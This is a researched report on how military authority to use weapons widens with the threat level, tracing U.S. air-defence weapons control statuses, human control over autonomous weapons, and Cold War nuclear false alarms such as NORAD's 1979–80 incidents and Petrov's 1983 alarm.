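# Automated Systems Whose Authority Widens with the Threat Level, and How False Alarms Escalate

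## What it means for authority to depend on the threat level

Many military systems work under permissions that widen as an attack seems more likely. When tensions are high, a missile crew, a warship or a nuclear command may be allowed to fire at something it would only have watched the day before, on weaker evidence or after consulting fewer people. The practice is old and has good reasons behind it, but it is risky because sensors and the people who read them make mistakes, and a mistake made while permissions are wide can kill people and provoke the other side.

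Suppose the radar of an air-defence battery near an air base picks up an aircraft descending towards the base. The aircraft does not answer IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. On a quiet day, the crew tracks the aircraft, reports it and waits while a higher headquarters checks flight plans and telephones civilian air traffic control. It turns out to be a charter flight with a faulty transponder. Now suppose the same aircraft flies the same course an hour after missiles have hit a neighbouring base. The crew has orders to fire at anything it cannot positively identify as friendly, headquarters is not answering, and the aircraft will be overhead in two minutes. The radar return is the same on both days, and only the crew's orders and circumstances have changed.

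### The basic terms

The threat level is the official or computed judgement of how likely an attack is at a given time. The U.S. Army's air-defence manual FM 3-01 (2020) describes a scale of three colours: white when an attack by aircraft or missiles is improbable, yellow when it is probable, and red when it is imminent or under way. The officer in charge of air defence for the whole theatre sets the baseline. Commanders of regions and sectors can raise the level for their own area on their own authority, but they need a superior to lower it below the baseline.

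Posture is a force's state of readiness and permission at a given threat level. It includes how many people man the equipment, whether the radar is transmitting, and the rules of engagement, which are orders that state when, against what and on whose approval force may be used. Authority is posture-dependent when the permitted actions, the evidence required or the approvals needed change with the posture. The right of self-defence does not depend on posture. Under the U.S. Army's rules, a unit under attack may defend itself whatever other orders are in force.

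Misclassification means assigning an object or signal to the wrong class, such as identifying an airliner as an attacking aircraft. A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is no attack, and a miss is a failure to warn of a real attack or to respond to it. Misclassification and false alarms often occur together, but a computer fault can produce a false alarm when nothing is in the sky, and a crew can misclassify an airliner during a real attack. The decision threshold is the strength of evidence at which a person or machine declares an object hostile. With the same sensors, a lower threshold leads to fewer misses but more innocent aircraft declared hostile. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and this report concerns escalation that is started by an error or worsened by one.

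### Hold, tight and free

In air defense, a commander sets the evidence needed before firing by declaring one of several weapons control statuses; the U.S. Army uses three. The status covers a particular area and time, and may apply to only one type of weapon, one block of airspace or one type of aircraft.

| Status | Target identified as hostile | Target not identified | Target identified as friendly |
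|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a higher order | Fire only in self-defence or on a higher order | Do not fire |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Fire | Do not fire | Do not fire |
| Weapons free | Fire | Fire | Do not fire |

The middle column matters most. Under weapons tight, the crew must hold fire until someone establishes that the aircraft is hostile, whereas under weapons free they may shoot until someone establishes that it is friendly. The unidentified aircraft may include an enemy, but also the charter flight and a friendly fighter with the wrong code loaded.

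The protection that weapons tight gives depends on another set of rules, the hostile criteria, which list the grounds for calling an aircraft hostile. The U.S. Army's examples are an aircraft that begins to attack, one that appears to be in an attack posture, and one that does not return an appropriate friendly code. If a commander adopts the last one, the silent charter flight could be in danger under weapons tight too.

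In the Army's scheme, the warning colour and the weapons control status are separate orders. A commander who declares red has an obvious reason to loosen the status, but must still decide to do so. Designers of a computerised system could link the two in software, so that a change of warning level would grant wider permissions without anyone deciding to.

### Three ways in which authority widens

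A higher threat level can allow more actions. A crew under weapons hold watches and reports, but under weapons tight it may also fire at an identified enemy that is not yet attacking it. A higher level can also allow action on weaker evidence, as when weapons tight changes to weapons free or the criteria for declaring a target hostile are loosened.

A higher threat level can also reduce the number of approvals needed to engage a target. The Army lets commanders place the power to authorise an engagement anywhere from the theatre's air-defence commander down to a single team. For example, when significant air threats are imminent or an air battle intensifies, that power may pass to the leaders of Avenger teams, who operate short-range missiles from a light vehicle. According to the Army, centralised control, in which a higher echelon must authorise each engagement, is meant to minimise the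 chance of shooting at friendly aircraft. Decentralised control, in which the higher echelon steps in only by exception, is meant to hit a hostile aircraft as soon as it comes within range.

These changes remove different safeguards. In the charter flight example, a strict standard of evidence would have saved the aircraft even if the crew needed nobody's approval, and a call to headquarters might have saved it even under a loose standard. When a higher threat level relaxes both the standard of evidence and the need for approval, neither safeguard can make up for the other.

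At the far end of the scale the approval that disappears is that of the last human being. There are three degrees of human control:

- **Human approval.** The machine may find, track and rank targets, but it engages only those that a person has selected.
- **Human veto.** The machine selects and engages targets by itself, while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Full automation.** The machine selects and engages targets with no person placed to intervene.

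The official American terms come from the U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It calls a weapon that needs human approval "semi-autonomous" and one that a human can veto "operator-supervised autonomous". The Department counts supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further human input after activation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to the phrase "human in the loop" and operator-supervised weapons to "human on the loop".

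Under human approval, a weapon does not fire if the operator is confused, distracted or too slow to respond. If the system then moves to human veto, the weapon fires in those same circumstances. For Patriot and THAAD missile batteries in automatic mode, the Army has a specific order, "engage hold", that prevents the battery from automatically engaging a specified target.

The same weapon can run under different degrees of human control, so the degree can vary with the threat level. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target. A change of policy could move such a drone from needing an operator's approval to attacking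 unless the operator vetoes it, with no change to the hardware.

Time pressure can also weaken human approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 policy proposal, describes an officer who has time to read a machine's confidence score but not to question it, and who approves the strike anyway. The proposal draws on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness of their surroundings, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. Drivers are only roughly comparable to weapons crews, as the proposal partly acknowledges, but the studies make it hard to treat a one-second approval as a separate safeguard. Attacks that shorten the available time also tend to come when the threat level is high.

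*Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in The American Mind, proposes tying machine authority explicitly to posture. Commanders would govern autonomous weapons through hold, tight and free, and a machine under weapons hold would need a person to authorise each engagement. An advantage, on this view, is that each status has a name and a commander who sets it and answers for the results. However, the essay would tie the status to how hard it is to tell targets from bystanders, and would keep the loosest settings for places where that is easy, such as a declared conflict zone at sea with little civilian traffic. A rule tied to the threat level can loosen control when this one would tighten it. An hour after an attack on an air base, for example, the threat level is at its highest, while the sky may be full of returning friendly aircraft and diverted airliners.

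### The cycle from sensor to reaction

The threat level governs how a force acts, and the results of its actions can in turn affect the threat level. The full cycle runs as follows:

1. Radars, satellites or other sensors deliver data.
2. A person or a program classifies the source of the data as an airliner, a friendly fighter, an incoming missile or mere noise.
3. Commanders or software combine these classifications with other intelligence into a threat level.
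4. The force applies a table of permissions, written in orders or in code, that sets out the actions, evidence and approvals for that level.
5. A crew or a machine acts within those permissions.
6. The opponent observes the action and reacts, perhaps by raising its own alert or by firing back.
7. The sensors pick up the reaction, which becomes new data.

A misclassification can lead to a wrong action against the misclassified object. It can also raise the threat level, which loosens the rules for every later contact, including unrelated ones. When the opponent reacts, the new data show real activity, which may seem to confirm the original mistake even though there was no attack.

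Such chains of reaction do occur. A paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, recounts one from 10 February 2018. Israel shot down an armed Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then struck the airbase it had taken off from. During that strike, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel responded by hitting Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange stopped after Russia intervened. Because the Israelis had identified the drone correctly, the episode is evidence for the later steps of the cycle but not for errors at the start. The paper also argues that in a tense period an opponent is more likely to read a machine's error as a deliberate attack, which would let a misclassification set off the same kind of chain.

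### Why forces accept the risk

The most obvious reason to delegate authority is short warning. The U.S. Army judges that Avenger teams and the guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells face threats too fast or too close for authorisation to travel up and down the chain of command, so it delegates those engagements to the lowest level that the rules permit. Some defences act too fast for a person to be involved. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the systems that protect armoured vehicles against anti-tank missiles work in milliseconds. The group proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement, but would exempt these systems.

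Saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more missiles or drones at once than a crew can handle one by one, are also a reason to give automated systems more authority. The Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It waives that review for supervised weapons that defend a manned installation or vessel against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that they select equipment, not people, as targets.

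Losing communications can also change who holds authority. A U.S. Army battery that has lost every link to its headquarters goes over to what the manual calls autonomous operations. "Autonomous" here refers to the unit's independence from headquarters, not to automation. The unit's own commander takes full responsibility for firing, under the last rules and weapons control status received. If the last status was weapons free, it stays in force until someone restores contact, even if the reason for it has passed. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), note that for centuries naval commanders sailed with orders telling them what to do once nobody could reach them. The modern term is predelegation, which means granting subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions. Some American commanders once held such authority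 even for nuclear weapons.

Feaver and Geers also describe the always/never dilemma that underlies all these arrangements. Political leaders wanted nuclear weapons always to be available for use, even after a surprise attack, and never to be used by accident or without proper authority. Many measures that served one goal put the other at risk. The leaders also wanted unusually strict civilian control, which made the balance harder still. The dilemma applies to conventional weapons too, with lower stakes. The Department of Defense acknowledges this in its definition of failure, under which reducing the risk of unintended engagements means lowering it to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The Department explicitly rules out reading this as a demand for the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could meet by never firing.

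Posture-dependent authority is an attempt to meet both demands at different times. In peacetime the rules favour "never", and as the threat rises they shift towards "always". This is sensible if the threat level is right. But if a false alarm has raised the level, the force has relaxed its safeguards when everything on its screens is an airliner, a friend, a neutral or an opponent who has not attacked.

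### Three links to test

Whether such authority turns misclassification into escalation depends on three separate links, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Lowering the decision threshold as the threat level rises should increase the rate of error almost by definition, and tension may also change how people read an ambiguous signal. Counting shootdowns in war and in peace can't establish whether a higher threat level itself causes more errors, because in wartime there are more contacts and they are harder to identify. Cases or experiments in which people judge similar signals at different threat levels provide better evidence.

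The charter flight suggests how a higher threat level could raise the harm done per error. The crew may be equally wrong about the aircraft on both days, but on the quiet day the error leads only to a telephone call. The harm depends on which actions the posture had already released, and on whether anyone still had the time and authority to stop them.

That harm may raise the threat level again, either directly, if a force mistakes the results of its own error for enemy action, or through the opponent's reaction. Without this link, an error can still kill people, but it does not lead to further errors. It could even make them less likely, since a government that has just shot down an airliner may tighten its rules, and an opponent that believes its explanation may not respond.

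## How warning systems set the threat level, and false alarms that raised it

The best-documented cases of an error raising the threat level come from nuclear early warning. Operators have minutes to judge whether missiles are on the way. Declassified American files record what the operators saw, how quickly they came to doubt it, and which forces moved in the meantime. Soviet and Russian cases are much less documented, and accounts of them depend heavily on a few people's recollections.

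In the late 1970s, American satellites watched for the heat of rocket motors, and radars on the ground looked for the missiles. Computers combined the reports at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed the results to three other command posts: the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Pentagon's alternate centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also reported directly to all four posts, so officers there could check NORAD's account of a submarine missile attack against the sensor reports.

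### Three conferences

When the data indicated a missile, or were merely ambiguous, officers at the four posts joined a telephone conference. There were three kinds of conference, and moving from one to the next amounted to raising the threat level. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this arrangement in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after the Armed Services Committee asked them to investigate a series of false alarms.

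| Conference | Who joined | What convened it | Which forces could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers at the four command posts | A detection that might be a missile launch, or a change to a sensor that might produce odd data | SAC crews could board their aircraft and start the engines |
| Threat Assessment Conference | More senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A judgement that a threat to North America was possible | Airborne command posts could take off, and bombers could prepare to |
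| Missile Attack Conference | The President and all senior personnel | A threat that persisted | Nuclear forces, if the President ordered retaliation |

Missile Display Conferences were routine. Any of the four duty officers could call one, and NORAD's commander ended it by judging whether the data indicated a threat. In principle he also decided whether to go on to a Threat Assessment Conference, although the Pentagon's duty officers convened some of these themselves. Under the 1977 procedures, if NORAD had medium or high confidence that an attack was under way, the next step was immediately a Missile Attack Conference. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a naval officer's thesis that modelled the process, links high confidence to confirmation by two different types of sensor, normally satellites and radars. When Marsh wrote, nobody had convened a Missile Attack Conference.

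SAC alerted its crews without waiting for any conference. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown (1980) explained why to President Carter in *False Missile Alerts*. He recalled that SAC had kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s. By 1980 it kept them on the ground, where incoming missiles could destroy them, so it had to raise their alert status at any indication of missiles, however improbable. The bombers' alert status thus depended on the raw warning, while that of the command aircraft depended largely on which conference was in session.

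A force that waited for both kinds of sensor to agree could lose its bombers and command posts while it waited, because missile flight times were so short. Marsh considered a submarine's missile that would land about twelve minutes after launch, and estimated that radar would confirm it between five and a half and nine and a half minutes into the flight. She allowed half a minute for NORAD's assessment and three minutes to carry out a launch order, which left the President three minutes to decide at best and no time at worst. For an intercontinental missile, which takes about half an hour, the President would have had 17 to 21 minutes.

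NORAD gave Marsh the number of conferences for each year from 1977 to 1983. The 1984 figures come from subtracting her numbers from the 1977 to 1984 totals published by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group.

| Year | Routine Missile Display Conferences | Missile Display Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
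| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| 1984 | 2,988 | 153 | no figure |

The routine conferences dealt with natural sources of heat, harmless launches and adjustments to the sensors. NORAD had set its decision threshold low to avoid missing a launch, and it accepted that this would lead to thousands of these conferences. The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold between 1977 and 1983. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and a change in the criteria for calling a conference, so the rise is not evidence that the system was getting worse.

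The zeros after 1980 also need careful interpretation. According to Marsh, by 1985 NORAD's commander would probably stop the process if the sensor site did not confirm what his own screens showed. A fault that led to a Threat Assessment Conference in 1979 might therefore have ended at the lower stage a few years later.

### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On the morning of 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning displays, and the computers automatically sent it to the other command posts. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that software simulating an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers and somehow crossed into the operational display. It corrects newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander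 later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

Brown's report to Carter gives the fullest account of the next few minutes. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, forwarded it but thought it added little to what Brzezinski had already told the President (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). The Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed details that were impossible in a real mass attack, and after about a minute the data at NORAD also began to look inconsistent. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference judged the attack spurious within six minutes of the first alarm.

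Other accounts say NORAD took eight minutes to assess the warning. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, test data flowed into the operational system for three minutes, and eight minutes after the data first appeared, NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. A 2020 National Security Archive headline also gives eight minutes, and puts the number of missiles at 1,400, but says NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Every other account says NORAD concluded the opposite, so the headline probably left out the word "no" by mistake.

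The remaining figures are compatible if they refer to different events. Officers suspected an error within a minute, the conference reached its conclusion within six, and NORAD issued its formal statement of confidence at eight minutes. NORAD's staff later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

NORAD still alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the President could direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base outside Washington without the President or the Secretary of Defense on board.

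Later writers say that nuclear forces were also alerted. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. He had an interest in reassuring the President, but seven months later he readily reported that SAC's crews had started their engines. His denial about November therefore deserves more weight than accounts written decades afterwards.

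The alarm brought a secret letter of complaint from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, but there is no sign that Soviet forces reacted.

### The night call to Brzezinski

The best-known story about this alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, who had served on the White House staff and later became Secretary of Defense, retold it in his 1996 memoir as he had heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Brzezinski was about a minute away from telephoning the President when Odom rang again with the news that no other warning system had detected an attack.

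Gates blamed exercise tapes, which points to the November 1979 alarm, but that one came in mid-morning, Washington time. The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. Its false totals, 200 missiles and then 2,020 on SAC's screen, are also close to the two figures in the story. Odom wrote that he monitored the conference call that night. Perhaps Brzezinski or Gates combined the cause of one alarm with the hour of the other. No published document from either date records the three calls. The story is therefore weak evidence that a false warning came within a minute of reaching the President, although something like it may well have happened.

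### 3 June 1980: a failed chip

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other posts by sending a dummy message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip in the device that prepared these messages began to fail and randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so the staff there could not see what they were sending.

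On 28 May the fault made SAC's display show 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody reacted. It recurred six days later and lasted half an hour. The sequence below comes mainly from *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter. The time of the Threat Assessment Conference comes from *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a military talking paper.

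| Minutes from first false display | Screens and decisions | Forces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 | None |
| Under 2 | SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch | Crews of bombers, tankers and SAC command aircraft board and start engines |
| Soon after | SAC's screen clears | Crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles | No further movement |
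| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and its duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference | The President's command aircraft taxies out, then holds |
| About 25 | The Pentagon calls a Threat Assessment Conference, and NORAD reports no attack | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 to 33 | The conference ends, then SAC's alert | Crews return to barracks |

The *New York Times* also reported that missile crews went on higher alert and that submarine crews received word of the warning, but the official summary of the incident mentions neither.

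Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that the command posts had disbelieved their screens within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, different posts had different numbers, and the numbers changed in ways that no real attack would produce. By the time the Pentagon's duty officer convened the Threat Assessment Conference, everyone involved thought the data were false. He convened it to close the incident and make sure all parties knew there was no threat.

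Pacific Command launched its aircraft because a Threat Assessment Conference was in session, and the plane stayed up for several hours. The crew's procedures depended on the type of conference, regardless of why it had been called. No one misread the evidence at that point. Because a rule linked the command's posture directly to the threat level, an officer who was trying to calm the situation sent another aircraft into the air.

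The false alarm recurred on 6 June because NORAD staff, trying to reproduce the error, had put the computers back into their 3 June configuration. Software meant to catch the error did not work in time. SAC's screen showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and crews again started their engines. NORAD declared within minutes that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers kept the incident from reaching a Threat Assessment Conference and that the President's command aircraft did not move.

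The false alarms had raised the threat level for minutes, but the military's lasting response was to require stronger evidence before moving the bombers. Budura's paper describes a new procedure under which SAC would not change its posture until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it. NORAD also changed the dummy message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and installed a display of what it was sending to others.

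### Real objects misread

The alarms of November and June came from inside the computers. In other cases, a sensor detected something real and people or software misclassified it. In October 1960, for example, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off the coast. Odom listened to the Threat Assessment Conference from home. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. NORAD's phrase was easy to misunderstand because its officers reported separately on whether the equipment was working and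 whether an attack was under way, and a working radar can track a harmless object.

By Odom's account, the duty officer should technically have gone on to a special emergency call with Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater later attributed the alarm to a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. But Odom had already reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), two days after the event, that further investigation had made this explanation look less probable and that the cause might stay unknown.

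In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kurile Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. NORAD's computers mapped the area where each might land, and one of these areas included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the President's command aircraft started to roll as it opened. Five minutes later, NORAD established that the missiles had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The launch was real and the officers were wrong only about where the missiles would land, so waiting was enough to correct the error. If a missile had been aimed at a coastal target, those five minutes would have been a large part of the warning time.

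### RYaN: a threat level computed over months

The American conferences dealt with an attack already in flight. Soviet leaders also wanted to know weeks or months ahead whether the West was preparing one. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, announced a programme to detect such preparations. The KGB and military intelligence ran it together. Its name, RYaN, abbreviates the Russian words for nuclear missile attack.

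Much of what the outside world knows about RYaN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Moscow sent his station lists of signs to look for, including lights burning late in government buildings, unusual numbers of cars parked outside them, blood-donor drives, and the movements of senior officials. A later KGB catalogue, which survives in East German files, lists 292 indicators.

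RYaN also had a computer model, which the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described in a secret 1990 review, declassified in 2015. The model drew on some 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, which its designers had chosen with the experience of the Second World War in mind. It set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. KGB analysts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. If it reached 40, the KGB and the military were to warn the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

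The model therefore computed a threat level, but largely from relative strength. Stagnation in the Soviet economy could lower the score even when no Western government was planning an attack. Presumably the reasoning was that a weaker country may be more tempting to attack, but weakness does not show that an attack is imminent.

Gordievsky recalled that his colleagues abroad did not believe an attack was coming, but sent in alarming observations because headquarters had asked for them. Headquarters could then take the volume of reports as a sign of danger. The threat level was therefore influencing the data that were supposed to determine it.

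No public evidence shows that the score automatically changed anyone's authority to use weapons. But the advisory board relayed a claim that the Soviet Union would have launched a pre-emptive attack within weeks if the score had dropped below 40. Censors removed the claim's source from the released text, and nothing else in the public record confirms the claim.

### 26 September 1983: five missiles on Petrov's screen

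Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at the control centre for Soviet warning satellites, south of Moscow, reported the launch of an American intercontinental missile. Within minutes it reported four more and rated the warning's reliability as high. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. The United States had over a thousand land-based missiles, and IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats his argument that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Operators saw no missile trails in the satellite images, and ground radars detected nothing afterwards. He admitted that he had been far from certain. Investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting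 off high clouds, which the satellite registered as a rocket's flame. The alignment that causes this occurs near the equinox.

In the 1990s Yury Votintsev, the general who had commanded Soviet missile and space defence, confirmed that the alarm had happened and that Petrov had handled it correctly. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) notes that some other Russians still denied that there had ever been false alarms. Petrov's own interviews, most of them given fifteen years or more after the event, are the main source for what he thought in those minutes, how uncertain he was and what he told his superiors on the telephone.

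Stanislav Petrov's importance depends on what would have happened if he had reported the alarm as a real attack. He had no authority to launch anything. His report would have gone to the General Staff, whose officers could have waited for radar confirmation, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has questioned whether Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone. But Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, relations with Washington were at their worst in years, and Soviet intelligence services were already searching for signs of attack. No account describes Soviet forces moving that night.

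### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar picked it up, and its early flight resembled that of a missile launched by an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Norway had told Russia of the launch weeks in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

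The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who, according to IPS, activated Russia's nuclear command system, which includes the briefcase through which he could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Within minutes it was clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and the alarm ended. No threats were exchanged, and no American forces are known to have moved in response.

The alarm came more than three years after the end of the Soviet Union, when there was no crisis between Moscow and Washington, yet it reached the head of state. None of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 is known to have reached the president while it lasted. Good relations did not keep the threat level from rising. They may have made it easier for Yeltsin and his generals to wait, but that is hard to establish. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the nuclear briefcase for the first time, but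 there is little independent evidence of how seriously the people around him took the warning.

### How close the calls were

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come anywhere near nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics produced false information, people recognised it as false, and they did nothing irrevocable. The senators considered starting the bombers' engines a prudent way to protect the aircraft, and civilian and military leaders would have had to make many more decisions before any attack. Brown had drawn the same lesson from November 1979, when he assured Carter that "the system corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way".

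Peter Huessy, a defence analyst who supports keeping American land-based missiles, argues in Warrior Maven that no conference has ever asked a President to consider using a nuclear weapon. But Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, counts two American and two Russian occasions when missile forces came close to launching.

The declassified files support the sceptics' account of the sequence of events. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers doubted the warning within minutes because independent sensors did not confirm it. Forden's description is too strong for those two alarms if "close to launching" means that someone with the authority to order a launch was about to give that order.

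In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, considers what would have happened under slightly worse conditions. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that a Soviet missile test during one of the alarms, or serious political tension, might have led nervous officers to launch the bombers or do something worse. He also attributes the repeated errors to how the organisations worked, and thinks that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape had failed to learn from those errors.

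Events in the months after November 1979 support Sagan on this last point. Before the incident, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests but been refused for lack of funds. Afterwards, Brown told Carter that new restrictions on testing had made a recurrence impossible. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the live system as real on 5 March 1980 and again the next day. A radar computer caused the first error, and an operator in Australia caused the second by putting a switch in the wrong position. NORAD had told everyone about the second test 72 hours ahead. The precautions limited the harm, as both errors led only to Missile Display Conferences and no forces moved.

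Marsh calculated the chance that two false alarms from different sensors would overlap, the coincidence that Sagan feared. She assumed that false alarms occur randomly and independently, at an average rate λ of one a year. The chance of a second alarm within a time t of the first is then 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when t is short. For intercontinental missiles she set t at 27 minutes, because the flight takes half an hour and the alarms had to overlap for at least three minutes to leave time to order a launch. The chance is therefore 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005, which gives an average wait of more than 19,000 years for an overlap.

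The result assumes that errors are independent. The chip fault produced three alarms in ten days, and the two test errors came on consecutive days. These clusters show that false alarms did not arrive at random, but they do not refute Marsh's figure, because neither involved two kinds of sensor both indicating a missile. She also assumed peacetime conditions. In a crisis, an opponent may move forces and test missiles more often, and a single cause could then produce false readings in several sensors at once.

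Sagan's scenario also requires less of a coincidence than Marsh's, because the second event could be a real Soviet test. NORAD held 78 conferences on possibly threatening detections in 1979. If these had been spread evenly over the year, the chance that one would begin during a given half-hour alarm would have been about 1 in 225. Most such detections would not have matched the false display, so they would more likely have caused confusion than made an attack look convincing. Still, the system had several serious alarms in a few years, so the risk was not negligible.

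The argument from calm politics is harder to test. Wright points out that low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start, and that tension rose sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. However, officers also resolved the alarms of March and June 1980, which came after the invasion, and Petrov rejected his alarm in one of the tensest months of the 1980s. These cases show that people can recognise a false alarm when relations are bad. But all of these alarms had a visible flaw, such as sensors that detected nothing or an implausibly small attack, and none came during a direct military confrontation.

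Hart and Goldwater also worried about the opposite risk, that officers would mishandle a real attack. They noticed confusion at the command posts even after officers had decided that the data were false, and wondered whether the same people could have coped with a real attack that began with stray signals. Brown also told Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause a real one to be ignored. An organisation that learns to distrust its screens will act on fewer false alarms but will be more likely to miss a real attack.

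Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear alert practices, thought the safeguards had also weakened because American war plans in the late 1970s added an option to launch missiles while an attack was still in flight, which reduced the insistence on waiting for proof. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not test that option because none produced the required confirmation from a second kind of sensor. The closest evidence of what happens when false warnings arrive during an acute crisis comes from October 1962, when some reached NORAD while American forces were already on high alert over Cuba.

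## Why the same signal looks more hostile when tension is high

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could compare a screen full of missiles with sensors that showed nothing. An air-defence crew often has no such check and may have only one radar track, which could be an airliner or an attacker. The crew must decide how much evidence is enough. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research in the 1940s and 1950s, is the standard way to analyse such decisions. It considers how well the evidence distinguishes attackers from innocent aircraft and, separately, where the operator sets the decision threshold.

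### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose a crew could combine everything it knows about a contact, such as its speed, height, course and IFF reply, into a single score. The more the contact looked like an attacker, the higher its score would be. Scores for innocent aircraft would vary, because one might have strayed from its airway and another might have a faulty transponder, and they would form a bell curve. Attackers' scores would form another bell curve, centred on a higher score. Where the curves overlap, the same score could come from either kind of aircraft.

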